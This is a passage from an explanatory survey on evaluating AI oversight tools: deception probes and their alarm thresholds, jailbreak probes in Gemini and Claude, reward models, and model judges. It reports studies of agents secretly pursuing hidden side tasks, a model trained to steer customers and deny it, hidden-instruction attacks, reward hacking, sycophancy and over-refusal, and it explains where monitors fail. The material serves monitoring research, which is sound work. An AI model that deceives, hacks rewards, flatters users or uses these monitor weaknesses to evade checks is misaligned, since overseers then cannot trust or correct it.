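A probe's threshold may not carry over to new cases, even if the probe ranks them well. Xueping Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested this on hidden-instruction attacks as well. One probe ranked the runs in which an agent obeyed the hidden instructions above the others with an AUROC of 0.92. Gao had set its threshold on separate cases to keep false alarms below 5 per cent, but on the test cases it never raised an alarm, so it missed all 38 in which the agent obeyed at least once. Two other monitors had thresholds meant to allow 10 per cent false alarms, but their actual rates were 19 and 20 per cent. The 38 positive cases were slightly fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had planned.

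False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly, and AUROC over individual checks doesn't measure this. If each check independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten checks is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent.

A developer needs many honest examples to set a strict threshold with confidence. The strictest threshold they can set from $m$ examples is the highest score among them. This threshold is too low if all $m$ examples score below the true cut-off for a false-alarm rate $\alpha$, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep this probability at or below 5 per cent, the developer needs at least 59 independent examples when $\alpha$ is 5 per cent and 299 when it is 1 per cent. The examples must also resemble the traffic in deployment, and a larger sample does not guarantee that.

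In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe to do well at low false-alarm rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for 10 per cent false alarms, recall rose from 78 to 81 per cent and actual false alarms fell from 9 to 7 per cent. A version aimed at 5 per cent had much worse recall, and Gao had already seen the test results, so this is only weak evidence that training for performance at low false-alarm rates would help.

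Small changes in a detector's reference data can also affect which attacks it detects. In *Beyond AUROC*, resampling one detector's reference examples changed its detection rate for one kind of attack from 0 to 100 per cent, while its overall AUROC stayed fairly stable.

### Training on many kinds of falsehood

The strongest evidence for deception probes comes from a much larger training set. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including games that reward deception, models under pressure to lie, and assistants that misreport what a tool returned. They trained probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false, so they did not have to define intent to deceive.

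One test of the probes used SHADE-Arena, where an agent works on a user's task and, in some runs, secretly pursues a second task. After each step, the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" was added, and the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No" were compared. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions.

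That small difference in AUROC corresponded to a much larger one in use. At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the best probe on the open model Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a text monitor running on Kimi K3, another large open model. For one of the three largest agents, the probes did not have a higher AUROC than the monitor, but the best probe still caught more at the 1 per cent rate. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full set, and every probe did far worse on the smallest models. Bajwa and Poesio's weak results may therefore be due more to their 306 statements and small model than to a general limit of probes.

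Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the test data itself, which avoided the problem that caused Gao's monitors to fail. Their 1 per cent false alarm rate also applies to single steps, so an honest run of 50 steps would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the steps were independent. In a second test environment with long runs, the question above produced too many false alarms, and they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task. They acknowledge that false alarms may be a challenge in real deployments.

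The same study also tested the probe on a model trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. With business customers, the probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials at a 2 per cent false alarm rate. With free users, it caught only 2 per cent at the same false alarm rate, no better than flagging replies at random, even though the AUROC was 0.75. The model behaved normally with free users, so it may not have "believed" it had the goal there. If so, those denials were not lies by the study's definition.

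### Probes in Gemini and Claude

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both described probes built for their products, and neither company chose its probes by AUROC. These probes detect harmful requests or answers rather than deception by the model, but their developers faced the same problem: the cases they look for are rare, and alarms are burdensome.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* chose thresholds and compared designs by a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed cyberattack requests, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The paper also trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

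The length of real inputs was a major obstacle. An attention probe missed 10 per cent of short attacks but 88 per cent of attacks hidden in very long inputs. It takes a weighted average over the whole input, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens dilute the effect of a short harmful passage. Using the highest score instead finds the passage, but a long harmless text is also more likely to contain one high score. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 44 per cent of ordinary long inputs.

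The probe the researchers selected averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3 per cent of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of ordinary long inputs. They would not have chosen it by AUROC on standard datasets, because on public classification tasks with a different model its median AUROC was 0.979, compared with 0.983 for the plain attention probe. The work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, although the selected probe missed 42 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

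Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) set every detector in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to refuse 0.1 per cent of a public collection of real chats, then compared how many known jailbreaks got through. This measure is close to recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. Their probe nearly matched a classifier built from a complete language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and needed negligible extra compute, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

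### Probes as a first filter

Anthropic therefore doesn't let the probe refuse anything by itself. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier, and the final decision combines both scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of all exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent of all exchanges for refusal. False alarms from the probe use some extra computing but rarely affect a user.

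Using a probe to screen inputs and passing only some of them to a larger model is the best answer to the base-rate problem, and the evidence for it is good where the target is misuse. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system needs about one-fortieth of the computing required to run the large classifier on everything. In about 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that worked on all the target questions. The mistakes of the probe and the classifier were also less similar than those of two text classifiers, which helps explain why combining them worked. In the Gemini study, a probe that consulted a language model only when unsure had a lower error than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

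A first filter still has to send most deceptive exchanges to the second check, because any that the probe marks as harmless never get there. If scores followed normal curves and the probe could send on 5.5 per cent of honest exchanges, an AUROC of 0.72 would mean catching about 22 per cent of deceptive ones, while 0.98 would mean about 90 per cent. By this estimate, Bajwa and Poesio's best probe would be a poor filter, and the probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues could be good ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend using probes on any potentially risky model, but they tested theirs as stand-alone monitors. A test of the filter would set the number of exchanges the second check can handle and measure how much deception the two stages catch together.

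## Reward models scored by preference accuracy

Developers use reward models to shape a model's behaviour during training, whereas probes monitor the model afterwards. A reward model's scores stand in for human judgement of qualities such as helpfulness that nobody can write down as a rule. Developers usually choose between reward models by preference accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred.

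### Learning from pairs

The training data consists of prompts with two answers each. A person or another model has compared the answers and marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. Most reward models learn from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

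Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers. A gap of 1 between them means a 73 per cent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 means 95 per cent. Training minimises $\log(1+e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}})$, which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy by having it score pairs of answers from outside its training data and counting how often the chosen answer scores higher. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two scores, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 3.

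### Picking an answer and training a policy

Developers use reward models in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest, with no change to the language model.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores change the language model, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is

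$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the policy before training, and the KL divergence measures how far apart they are. The penalty $\lambda$ discourages the policy from drifting too far.

Best-of-N usually optimizes against the reward model much less than reinforcement learning does. Its KL divergence from the original policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and only 5.9 for a thousand. Reinforcement learning can keep moving the policy throughout training, towards answers unlike any in the accuracy test.

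### Early tests with a gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) studied what happens when answers are optimised against a reward model. Because people can't judge every answer that training produces, a "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and its preferences were used to train other reward models, the proxies. The researchers then optimised answers against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score could rise at first and then fall. The curves were regular enough to fit scaling laws to them. Most later studies borrowed the design, including its main weakness, that the gold standard is itself a model.

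Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used it to test accuracy directly. They trained ten reward models from the same small Llama model on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Every model then took a turn as the gold standard with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they measured the proxy's accuracy and how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

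$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is the average gold score. The numerator uses a policy optimised against the proxy, and the denominator uses one optimised against the gold model with the same settings. If training against the gold model would raise the score by 2 points and training against the proxy raises it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.75.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems to understate those figures, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. They also averaged the reciprocal rank of the policy from the most accurate proxy. For PPO the average was 0.52, about what it would be if that policy always ranked second out of nine.

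They also worked out what accuracy would tell a developer if the only problem were regressional Goodhart, with random, normally distributed errors. Their equations reduce to a simple rule. At accuracy $a$, the share of an apparent improvement that is real is

$$\sin^2\left(\pi\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

which is half at 75 per cent accuracy and about 90 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy. In that world accuracy would be all a developer needed to know. The actual results had outliers far from the predicted curve. With one gold model, best-of-N hardly ever lowered the gold score, however many answers there were to choose from. With another, nearly every proxy eventually made it fall, including proxies of similar accuracy. Since the reward models differed only in randomly flipped labels, this design was already kind to accuracy. Real reward models also have systematic faults, such as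 a liking for long answers.

Changing the test pairs improved the prediction somewhat. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared one of the best answers with a middling one, presumably because a trained policy produces mostly good answers and the reward model has to distinguish between them. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation for PPO only from 0.64 to 0.67.

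### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

Over-optimisation moves a policy too far in the wrong direction. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identified a different problem: an accurate reward model may hardly move the policy at all.

Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt, each with probability 1/3. In the simplest kind of policy, every answer has its own adjustable number (a logit) that sets its probability. The first training step changes an answer's logit in proportion to

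$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar{r}\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's probability, $r(y)$ its score and $\bar{r}$ the average score. Two reward models, A and B, score the answers as follows:

| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Pairs in the right order | Push on the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.0033 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.211 |

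Model B gets a pair wrong but pushes the best answer up 63 times harder. Because of its mistake, it pushes the middle answer down harder than the worst one.

Model A becomes the better choice for best-of-N. If the policy draws two answers at random, model A always picks the better one. Model B picks the worst answer over the middle one when those two are drawn, which happens two times in nine. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores.

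For policy training, the important quantity is reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the answers that the policy itself tends to give to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]$$

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. If $V$ is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. The inaccurate model in the proof scores a very good answer far above all others, and its ordering of the rest hardly matters.

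No reward model is best for every policy, because reward variance depends on the policy's answers. For example, a reward model might give one excellent answer a high score and all others the same low score. A policy that sometimes writes the excellent answer learns quickly from this reward model, but one that almost never writes it gets almost only identical scores and learns slowly. The results that compare reward models assume a simple policy with one logit per answer, and all the proofs assume exact gradients, which real training runs don't have.

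The experiments used an ordinary language model, Pythia-2.8B, with a strong public reward model as the ground truth. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. They made a sixth by taking the ground truth and shrinking its scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts, which left every ordering intact. They put all scores on a common scale, so the variances are comparable:

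| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with shrunken scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, one of the proxies raised the ground-truth score faster than training on the ground truth did. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse, so accuracy matters more the longer training runs.

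After one epoch, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial sixth model, and six models is a very small sample. With a smaller policy, the correlation for variance alone dropped to 0.41. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the first policy's improvement and 0.89 with the smaller policy's. A further experiment with four public reward models showed that high variance alone does not make a reward model good. The least accurate of them had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most in training, but the policies did not improve to match.

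Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from taking the test pairs from the policy itself. But Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy only on other models' answers trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without getting better. The likely reason for the difference is that Wen's ten reward models all learned from the same kind of answers, so a model that did well on one source did well on others. Developers comparing reward models with different origins are in a situation closer to the one Razin and colleagues studied.

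### Whether normalising the scores removes the effect

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the three-answer example, the best answer's score becomes +1.22 under model A and +1.41 under model B, so the 63-fold difference shrinks to 15 per cent. In a group of only two answers, any gap produces the same positive and negative scores, so only the order of the answers is preserved.

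GRPO should therefore work with a perfectly accurate reward model whose only fault is small gaps between rewards. It would largely undo the thousandfold shrinking in Razin's experiment, because all the rewards for an affected prompt were shrunk together. The experiment's own normalisation could not undo this, since it used a single average and standard deviation for all prompts. Razin and colleagues also tried multiplying the rewards, which did not change the trends, and they suspect that this amplifies the noise in the estimated gradients. They used GRPO to repeat their comparison of public reward models, but those models differ in accuracy as well as variance, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of normalising.

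When a reward model gives the answers to a prompt similar scores, the differences may be mostly error. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.05 on another, errors make up about 4 per cent of the variance in scores on the first and 80 per cent on the second. GRPO gives both prompts the same weight because it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores. Without that division, the second prompt would count for much less.

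The evidence on whether this matters in practice is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that, with a Bradley-Terry reward model, leaving out the division by each prompt's standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things equal, the minimum noise in GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt is inversely proportional to the reward variance. By contrast, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) found that the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference at 7 billion. GRPO removes the effect of reward scale, but it treats small reward gaps the same whether they are correct or noise.

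### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* provides the widest comparison of accuracy with actual use. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

To test best-of-N, the researchers had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks. They then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. Scores on individual parts of the benchmark were also informative, and the mathematics score was an especially good predictor of how well a reward model picked answers in mathematics and coding. This is good evidence that accuracy is a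 useful metric for choosing a reward model to filter finished answers.

For policy training, the researchers ran PPO with 17 of the reward models, always starting from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. A version trained by direct preference optimisation, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. PPO reached about the same level with all the decent reward models from a suitable background, whether they scored 50 or 68 on the benchmark. It did worse with very poor reward models. Benchmark accuracy was therefore useful for ruling out bad reward models but not for ranking good ones.

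Accuracy also misranked reward models. Some of the highest-scoring ones were trained from Llama Instruct, which is related to Tulu but had different later training, and these often failed to improve the policy. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Performance also fell, though less, when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Other accuracy benchmarks also predicted best-of-N performance well but PPO performance badly.

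The experiment does not explain why shared ancestry matters. One possible explanation, based on Razin's theory, is that a reward model with different ancestry separates this particular policy's answers poorly, but nobody measured the variance here. *RewardBench 2* advises copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model, instead of downloading the top entry. The reward models may also look more alike than they are because the researchers reported the best intermediate version of each policy over several settings, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still be scored at its peak.

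### Trained policies in 2026

Newer reward models often write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these with similar accuracy. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored 74.1 and 74.7 per cent on one accuracy benchmark, 87.9 and 88.5 on *RewardBench 2*, and 65.2 and 65.1 on a third. The paper then used each to train the same small policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

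Gemini 3 Pro checked the reasoning of RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B against reference explanations. By this check, 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on the first benchmark rested on a wrong reason, such as the answer's bullet points, compared with 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's. A policy can exploit a preference for bullet points by adding them to every answer.

Lai and colleagues therefore propose counting a verdict as correct only if its reasoning is also sound. Across their reward models, this stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policies' performance, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. Much of that gap comes from the one collapse, though. Without RRM-32B, the published scores of the other six reward models give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score, which is still better, and 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy. The tests covered science,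 coding, following instructions and general chat.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a clearer reversal in creative writing. For *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, they trained reward models of five sizes to compare two stories, some by reasoning first and some by answering immediately. The reasoning models were more accurate at every size. But when both kinds were used to train policies under matched conditions, the immediate-answer models produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, and in five of those seven the advantage exceeded the statistical uncertainty.

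A more accurate model could be a worse teacher, even within one training run. One reasoning model was a better teacher at 79.2 per cent accuracy than it was 50 steps later, at 82.3 per cent.

A gold model trained on Reddit votes judged which stories were better. Like the reward models that won, it answered immediately, so it may share their preferences. When another model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the immediate-answer side 42 times, which is too close to half to show which side was better. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the winning policy began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues present their finding as conditional on the gold model, and the repeated opening is a good reason to take that condition seriously.

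Some researchers are trying to build better proxies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. Another approach is to estimate the trained policy without training it. In theory, the best policy for a reward $r$ has log-probabilities equal to the original policy's plus a multiple of $r$, apart from a constant for each prompt. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, its policy's log-probabilities are therefore a weighted combination of the old policies' log-probabilities. *PoEM* (2026) uses existing policies in this way to predict the result of training on a new reward, and reports that the approximation often works even when the new reward isn't exactly a weighted sum of the old ones. If the method proves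 reliable, developers could compare reward models by their likely policies using much less compute.

### Refusals

Almost all of this evidence concerns general quality. None of the seven best-of-N tasks in *RewardBench 2* measures safety, and its PPO result is a single average that could hide a change in safety. None of the studies so far trained policies with a range of reward models and compared the reward models' accuracy scores with how harmful the policies became.

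The closest evidence on safety use is a breakdown by Wen and colleagues. Reward models' accuracy on safety prompts had a rank correlation of 0.69 with best-of-N results on safety prompts and 0.53 with PPO results. Another reward model scored those results, so the correlations measure agreement about preferences, not harm.

Accuracy on safety prompts may also be a poor way to choose among good reward models. The 21 leading models in the *RewardBench 2* table all score between 88 and 97 per cent on safety, but between 35 and 66 per cent on precise instructions. Each safety item pairs one answer that declines the request with three that comply. A reward model that simply favoured refusals should do very well on these items, but a policy trained with it could refuse harmless requests, which developers need to test for separately.

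### Sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising a reward makes sycophancy more common. Suppose the original policy agrees with a false claim with probability $p$ and otherwise corrects it. Under light optimisation of strength $\beta$, the probability of agreeing changes by about

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,\big(\bar{r}_{\text{agree}}-\bar{r}_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

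where the last two terms are the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers. Sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. It hardly changes if the policy almost always corrects the user already, because $p$ is then close to zero.

Averages can be misleading under stronger optimisation, because rare answers with very high scores are selected more often. Suppose a policy agrees with the user half the time and corrects them the other half. Every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3, perhaps because it is especially charming. The reward model scores the correction higher in 90 per cent of pairs. Best-of-4 sampling lowers the rate of agreement from 50 to 23 per cent, but best-of-16 raises it to 56 per cent and best-of-64 to 96 per cent, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer that scores 3. A developer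 who checked accuracy and tested only best-of-4 sampling would miss this rise.

Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models favoured agreement on a considerable share of prompts, and that this bias predicted whether sycophancy would rise. They trace the bias to data labellers, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. If so, preference accuracy can't reveal the problem, because a reward model that copies the labellers' bias matches their labels. A more direct check, which takes little work, is to compare the reward model's scores for the policy's own answers that agree with the user and those that correct the user. The paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop sycophancy from increasing.

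### Reward hacking with a safety judge

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied policies trained directly for safety. The reward came from Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. On harmful prompts, a policy earned one minus this probability. On harmless prompts, it earned more for not refusing, so it couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

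In a test on human-labelled answers before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers as safe and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Plain accuracy would count both kinds of error equally, but the difference matters a great deal for training because a policy could learn to produce the harmful answers that Jev passes.

The researchers used another safety classifier to track how many harmful answers Jev confidently passed during training. With the probability as the reward, the number fell in all 11 runs, though not always by a clear margin. It usually fell more slowly than the harm Jev detected, so a growing share of the remaining harm was the kind Jev misses. When the reward also included helpfulness, the success rate of attacks on a Llama model fell from 28.7 per cent to at most 3.3 per cent on a standard test.

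Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler reward on the Llama model: 1 if Jev put the probability of harm below a half, and 0 otherwise. The amount of harm that Jev confidently passed rose in both runs. This may be because an answer with a 49 per cent chance of being harmful now received the same reward as one with a 1 per cent chance. Jev's verdicts on any fixed set of answers, and therefore its accuracy at that threshold, are the same under both rewards, so the difference showed up only when the policies were trained.

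## Model judges scored by agreement with people

Jev, which supplied the reward in the safety experiment by Lee and colleagues, acted as a model judge by grading another model's answers. Researchers more often use judges to measure models than to train them. They show a judge two systems' answers to the same request, ask which is better, and rank the systems by their wins. They also have judges mark answers as safe or unsafe to calculate an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that get a harmful answer. More recently, they have asked judges to grade research proposals. Judges also produce the interpretability scores of SAEs and decide whether AuditBench's investigator has succeeded.

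Researchers usually choose a judge by collecting human verdicts on a sample of answers and keeping the model that matches those verdicts most often. But they mostly want the judge for comparing systems, and a judge that matches people on most answers can still rank two systems in the wrong order.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest score is the percentage of answers on which the judge and people give the same verdict. It makes judges look good whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. If people call 15 per cent of answers unsafe, a program that calls everything safe agrees with them 85 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

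$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_k q_k$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. People put a share $p_k$ of the answers in category $k$, and the judge puts a share $q_k$ there. For the program that calls everything safe, $P_e$ is also 0.85, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 counts as fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

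*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models at marking answers against a reference answer. Pairs of human experts had an average kappa of 0.80 on this task. The scores of 36 models correlated with the average human score at 0.80 or higher, and 27 of those models also had a kappa close to or above the human level. Han and colleagues argue that correlation alone is not enough, because a judge could correlate perfectly with people while always marking too harshly.

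A judge's harshness matters when a developer needs an accurate number, for instance to release a model only if fewer than 1 per cent of its answers are unsafe. It matters much less when the developer is only comparing systems. A judge that takes 0.3 points off every answer still ranks the systems in the same order, even though its kappa, which measures agreement with people, falls.

### How the better-agreeing judge can rank worse

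Suppose people have labelled 100 answers from each of two systems and found 10 unsafe answers from system A and 20 from system B. Judge 1 flags all 10 of A's unsafe answers and five of its safe ones, but only eight of B's unsafe answers and none of its safe ones. Judge 2 flags 80 per cent of the unsafe answers and 20 per cent of the safe ones on both systems.

| | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
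| Answers from A called unsafe | 10 | 15 | 26 |
| Answers from B called unsafe | 20 | 8 | 32 |
| Agreement with people | | 91.5% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | | 0.63 | 0.43 |

Judge 1 does better on both scores, but its results make A look almost twice as dangerous as B. Judge 2 ranks A and B in the correct order, even though it makes more than twice as many mistakes as Judge 1.

The difference comes from how errors enter the count. If a share $p$ of a system's answers is unsafe, and the judge catches a share $t$ of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones, it reports

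$$m = pt + (1-p)f$$

When $t$ and $f$ are the same for both systems, the reported gap is

$$m_A - m_B = (p_A - p_B)(t - f)$$

so the order is right on average whenever the judge flags unsafe answers more often than safe ones. Judge 2 shrinks the true gap from 10 percentage points to 6. A researcher using it needs about 440 answers from each system to distinguish the expected gap from chance, compared with about 96 using perfect labels. More answers can't rescue judge 1, because its error rates differ between the systems. Agreement pools all the answers and hides that difference.

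A researcher who knows $t$ and $f$ can solve the first equation for $p$ and correct the count. For judge 2, this recovers the true 10 and 20 per cent. For judge 1, error rates pooled over both systems give 21 per cent for A and 9 per cent for B, which is still the wrong order. The correction works only with separate error rates for each system, which require human labels for both.

The problem is worse when harm is rare. Suppose model X gives 5 unsafe answers in 1,000 and model Y gives 10. A judge flags all of them, but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of X's safe answers and 1 per cent of Y's, perhaps because X discusses dangerous subjects more openly while staying within the rules. The judge therefore flags about 25 answers from X and 20 from Y, which ranks X as less safe than Y even though the judge agrees with people on 98.5 per cent of answers.

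### Swapping the judge

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured model judges' agreement with people and their rankings of systems on the same data. They used 4,000 comparisons covering nine systems from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Five judge models from three companies read each pair of answers in both orders. Han and Kim recorded a tie when a judge chose a different system after the order changed.

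The researchers preregistered their hypotheses. Based on earlier work, they expected low agreement on single verdicts (median kappa below 0.6) but rankings close to the human ranking (median Kendall's tau above 0.8).

| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Kendall's tau | Pairs of systems reversed, of 36 | Pairs unsettled, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 | 1 |
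| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 | 16 |

Median kappa was 0.217, as low as expected, but median tau was only 0.667. The choice of judge changed the ranking a lot. One judge, Luna, ranked the systems almost at random, but Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off and can't tell whether the model or the setting caused this.

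Among these five judges, those with a higher kappa (agreement with voters) ranked the systems better or equally well. Both measures came from the same votes, which may have made them agree more closely. The level of kappa would have misled a researcher, because Haiku's 0.27 is only "fair" by the usual convention, yet Haiku reversed just two pairs of systems. Consistency was a worse guide than kappa. Opus gave the same verdict in both orders most often, in 89 per cent of comparisons, but reversed six pairs.

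Voters had a fairly clear preference in 23 pairs of systems. The last column of the table counts how many of those pairs had a judge that did not reliably pick the system voters preferred, even with the largest samples tested (up to 100 verdicts). Haiku and Flash-Lite each failed on one pair and needed only 25 verdicts on the other 22. Choosing a better judge therefore helped far more than collecting more verdicts from a poor one.

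With only nine systems to rank, tau cannot distinguish systematic from random errors by a judge. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same tie and agreement rates as the real ones but with random disagreements. The observed tau for every real judge, even Luna, fell within the range of these simulations.

A breakdown by company shows the uneven errors of the worked example. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than voters did and Google's 0.114 lower. Voters had put the three Anthropic systems in the last three places, so Luna's preference for them probably explains much of why its ranking differed from the voters'. Flash-Lite scored Google's systems 0.155 higher than voters did and Anthropic's 0.110 lower. Voters already preferred Google's systems to Anthropic's, so this bias mostly exaggerated an existing gap. With a different set of systems,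 the same bias could seriously distort the ranking.

### Checking one judge with another

Researchers without human labels often repeat a comparison using a judge from another company and trust the result if the two judges agree. Han and Kim tested this practice on the 23 pairs of systems where the voters' preference was statistically significant.

Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached the voters' conclusion on 22 of 23 pairs. Both were wrong on the same pair, so checking one against the other didn't catch the error. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's mistakes but left a conclusion on only eight pairs, seven of them correct. A second judge can therefore expose a bad one, but requiring the two to agree can leave many pairs without a conclusion. Agreement alone also doesn't show whether both judges are accurate,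 like Haiku and Flash-Lite, or one is unreliable, like Luna.

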